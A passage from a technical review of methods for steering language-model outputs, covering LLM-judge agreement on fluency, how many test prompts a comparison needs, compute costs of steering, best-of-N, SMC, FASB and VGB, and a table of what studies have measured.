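|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Consistency with the source | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | −0.11 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.52 |

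Both judges disagreed with the experts on fluency more than would be expected by chance, as did untrained human raters, whose alpha was −0.39. The rubric may partly explain this, since it penalised formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case. Alpha also falls when a judge is consistently harsher than the experts, even if it ranks the texts in the same order.

Judges are therefore useful for detecting collapsed text, but a small difference in average fluency between two mostly fluent methods means little. Comparing replies in pairs and having people rate a sample should help. Some precautions take little work:

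- *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) presents each pair in both orders, in case the judge favours the first text.
- *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) hides the prompt, steering strength and layer from the fluency judge.
- *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* tells the judge not to penalise a reply for stopping at the token limit.

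### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose one method succeeds 90% of the time and another 95%. With one reply per prompt and separate prompts for each method, the number of prompts that each method needs is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.05) / 0.05² ≈ 431

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the methods are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the real difference. With 100 prompts per method, the chance of detecting it is about 27%.

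Testing both methods on the same prompts usually reduces the number of prompts needed, because only prompts on which the results differ help tell the methods apart. If 7% of prompts succeed only with the better method and 2% only with the worse one, about 275 prompts are enough.

Extra replies to the same prompt add less information about a method's success rate than replies to new prompts do. Ten replies to each of 43 prompts make 430 replies, but if success on replies to the same prompt has a correlation of 0.5, the estimated success rate is only as precise as one from 78 independent replies.

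Judge errors sharply increase the number of prompts needed. If the judge mislabels 10% of successes and 10% of failures, true success rates of 90% and 95% appear as 82% and 86%. The gap shrinks from five points to four, each measured rate becomes noisier, and the test needs about 1,300 prompts per method.

### What a 200-token reply costs

Four quantities describe most of the cost: how many tokens the model processes, how often a scorer runs, how many texts the program holds in memory, and how long the user waits. The table compares six methods on one 200-token reply under these assumptions:

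- The model runs 50 steps per second, whether it extends one text or 32 side by side. The time to read the prompt is negligible, and so is the time for steering and for probes.
- The gate tests every token with a probe.
- Best-of-16 and SMC draw from the unsteered model and use a separate scoring model, which takes 0.1 seconds to rate 16 texts. SMC scores its particles every 20 tokens.
- FASB's detector fires at token 17, and the program steps back ten tokens.
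- VGB has consistent scores from a probe, tries 32 candidate tokens per step and stops at the first finished text.

| Method | Tokens processed | Scorer calls | Texts in memory | Time to first word | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steering | 200 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 s | 4 s |
| Gating | 200 | 200 (probe) | 1 | 0.02 s | 4 s |
| FASB | 210 | 8 (probe) | 1 | 0.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Best-of-16 | 3,200 | 16 | 16 | 4.1 s | 4.1 s |
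| SMC, 16 particles | 3,200 | 160 | 16 | 5 s | 5 s |
| VGB | 1,280,000 | 1,280,000 (probe) | 1, plus 32 candidate tokens | 13 min | 13 min |

VGB's figures follow from the H² rule, which gives 40,000 steps for 200 tokens. The probe can score a candidate only after the model has processed it, which multiplies the work by 32. If the scorer needed only the text, as a search for the letter "e" does, the model would process about 20,000 tokens, one for each token the walk adds. Generation would also take less time, because deletions would not need a new model pass.

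Larger moves would help more, and Rohatgi and colleagues define VGB for blocks of text as well as single tokens. With ten blocks of 20 tokens, the same rule gives 100 steps. If each step tries 32 candidate blocks, the model generates 64,000 tokens in about 40 seconds, which is still 20 times as many tokens as with SMC. Nobody seems to have measured how using blocks in VGB affects coherence.

The compute SMC needs depends heavily on its scorer. A scoring model that keeps its own cache processes each of the 3,200 tokens once, as in best-of-16. One that reprocesses every text in full at each check processes 17,600. Drawing particles from a steered model means the unsteered model must also process 3,200 tokens, which requires a second cache. In Chan and colleagues' version of the algorithm, the run lasts until every particle has finished, so one long text can delay the reply. But as McCurdy and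 colleagues point out, the program can discard a particle as soon as its partial score reaches zero, which avoids generating the rest of that text.

Replies this short need little extra memory. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cache for 200 tokens takes about 26 megabytes at 16-bit precision, so 16 texts need about 0.4 gigabytes, while the model's weights take 16 gigabytes. The short waits for best-of-16 and SMC depend on spare hardware. On a busy server, 16 parallel texts use capacity that could have served other users.

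Tokens per successful reply can be a better basis for comparing methods than tokens per attempt. If fixed steering succeeds 70% of the time and a reliable check catches the failures, retrying takes 286 tokens on average, less than a tenth of what best-of-16 generates. That average holds only if failures are random, because every retry may fail on a prompt where the vector points the wrong way.

### What studies have measured so far

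A few studies compare methods directly. Besides the fixed steering already described, Cheng and colleagues tested a second form of fixed steering and the prompt gate CAST on TruthfulQA. The second form scored 60.0 for truth multiplied by informativeness and CAST scored 58.3, both well below FASB. A version of FASB that uses average activations instead of trained probes did best, at 83.9. Cheng and colleagues did not test best-of-N or a prompt asking for truthful answers.

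Other studies directly compare fixed steering with prompting, gating and sentence selection; best-of-N with SMC; and VGB with block best-of-N. Comparisons of SMC with activation steering, FASB with best-of-N, and VGB with SMC are indirect because they draw on results from different studies. Comparisons within a column of this table are also indirect, except between methods tested in the same study.

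| Method | Coherence | Behaviour | Cost | Models | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steering | Judge ratings, perplexity, repetition | Traits, concepts, toxicity, honesty | Rarely timed, close to ordinary generation | 0.6 to 70 billion parameters | Equal-budget test against best-of-N |
| Schedules and gating | Judge ratings, perplexity, repetition | Refusal, honesty, compassion, toxicity | Rarely timed | 1.7 to 70 billion | Comparison with SMC |
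| Best-of-N and sentence selection | Perplexity, unusable answers | Six behaviours, human preferences | Number of drafts | 8 to 32 billion | Judged coherence at equal budget |
| SMC from the unsteered model | Judged relevance and grammar | Grammar, code, maths | Seconds, tokens, particles | 0.5 to 8 billion | Sustained tone, comparison with steering |
| SMC with learned twists | Distance from the target, a few samples read | Toxicity and sentiment in 10 to 20 tokens | Particles, time per pass | 33 million parameters to GPT-2 Medium | Full-length replies |
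| Steered particles with corrected weights | None, except as part of the pass test | How often rare behaviours occur | Samples needed | GPT-2 Small, five safety-trained models | Resampling together with coherence |
| FASB | Informativeness only | Truthfulness | Extra tokens | LLaMA2-7B-chat for written answers | Fluency, prompting, best-of-N |
| Guard model with backtracking (CARE) | Preference against GPT-4o | Harmful answers | Tokens the user waits | Qwen2.5 7B | Activation steering |
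| VGB | Paired judgements, probability | Missing letter, brackets, test cases | Steps | Small bracket model, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Tone, long texts, comparison with SMC |
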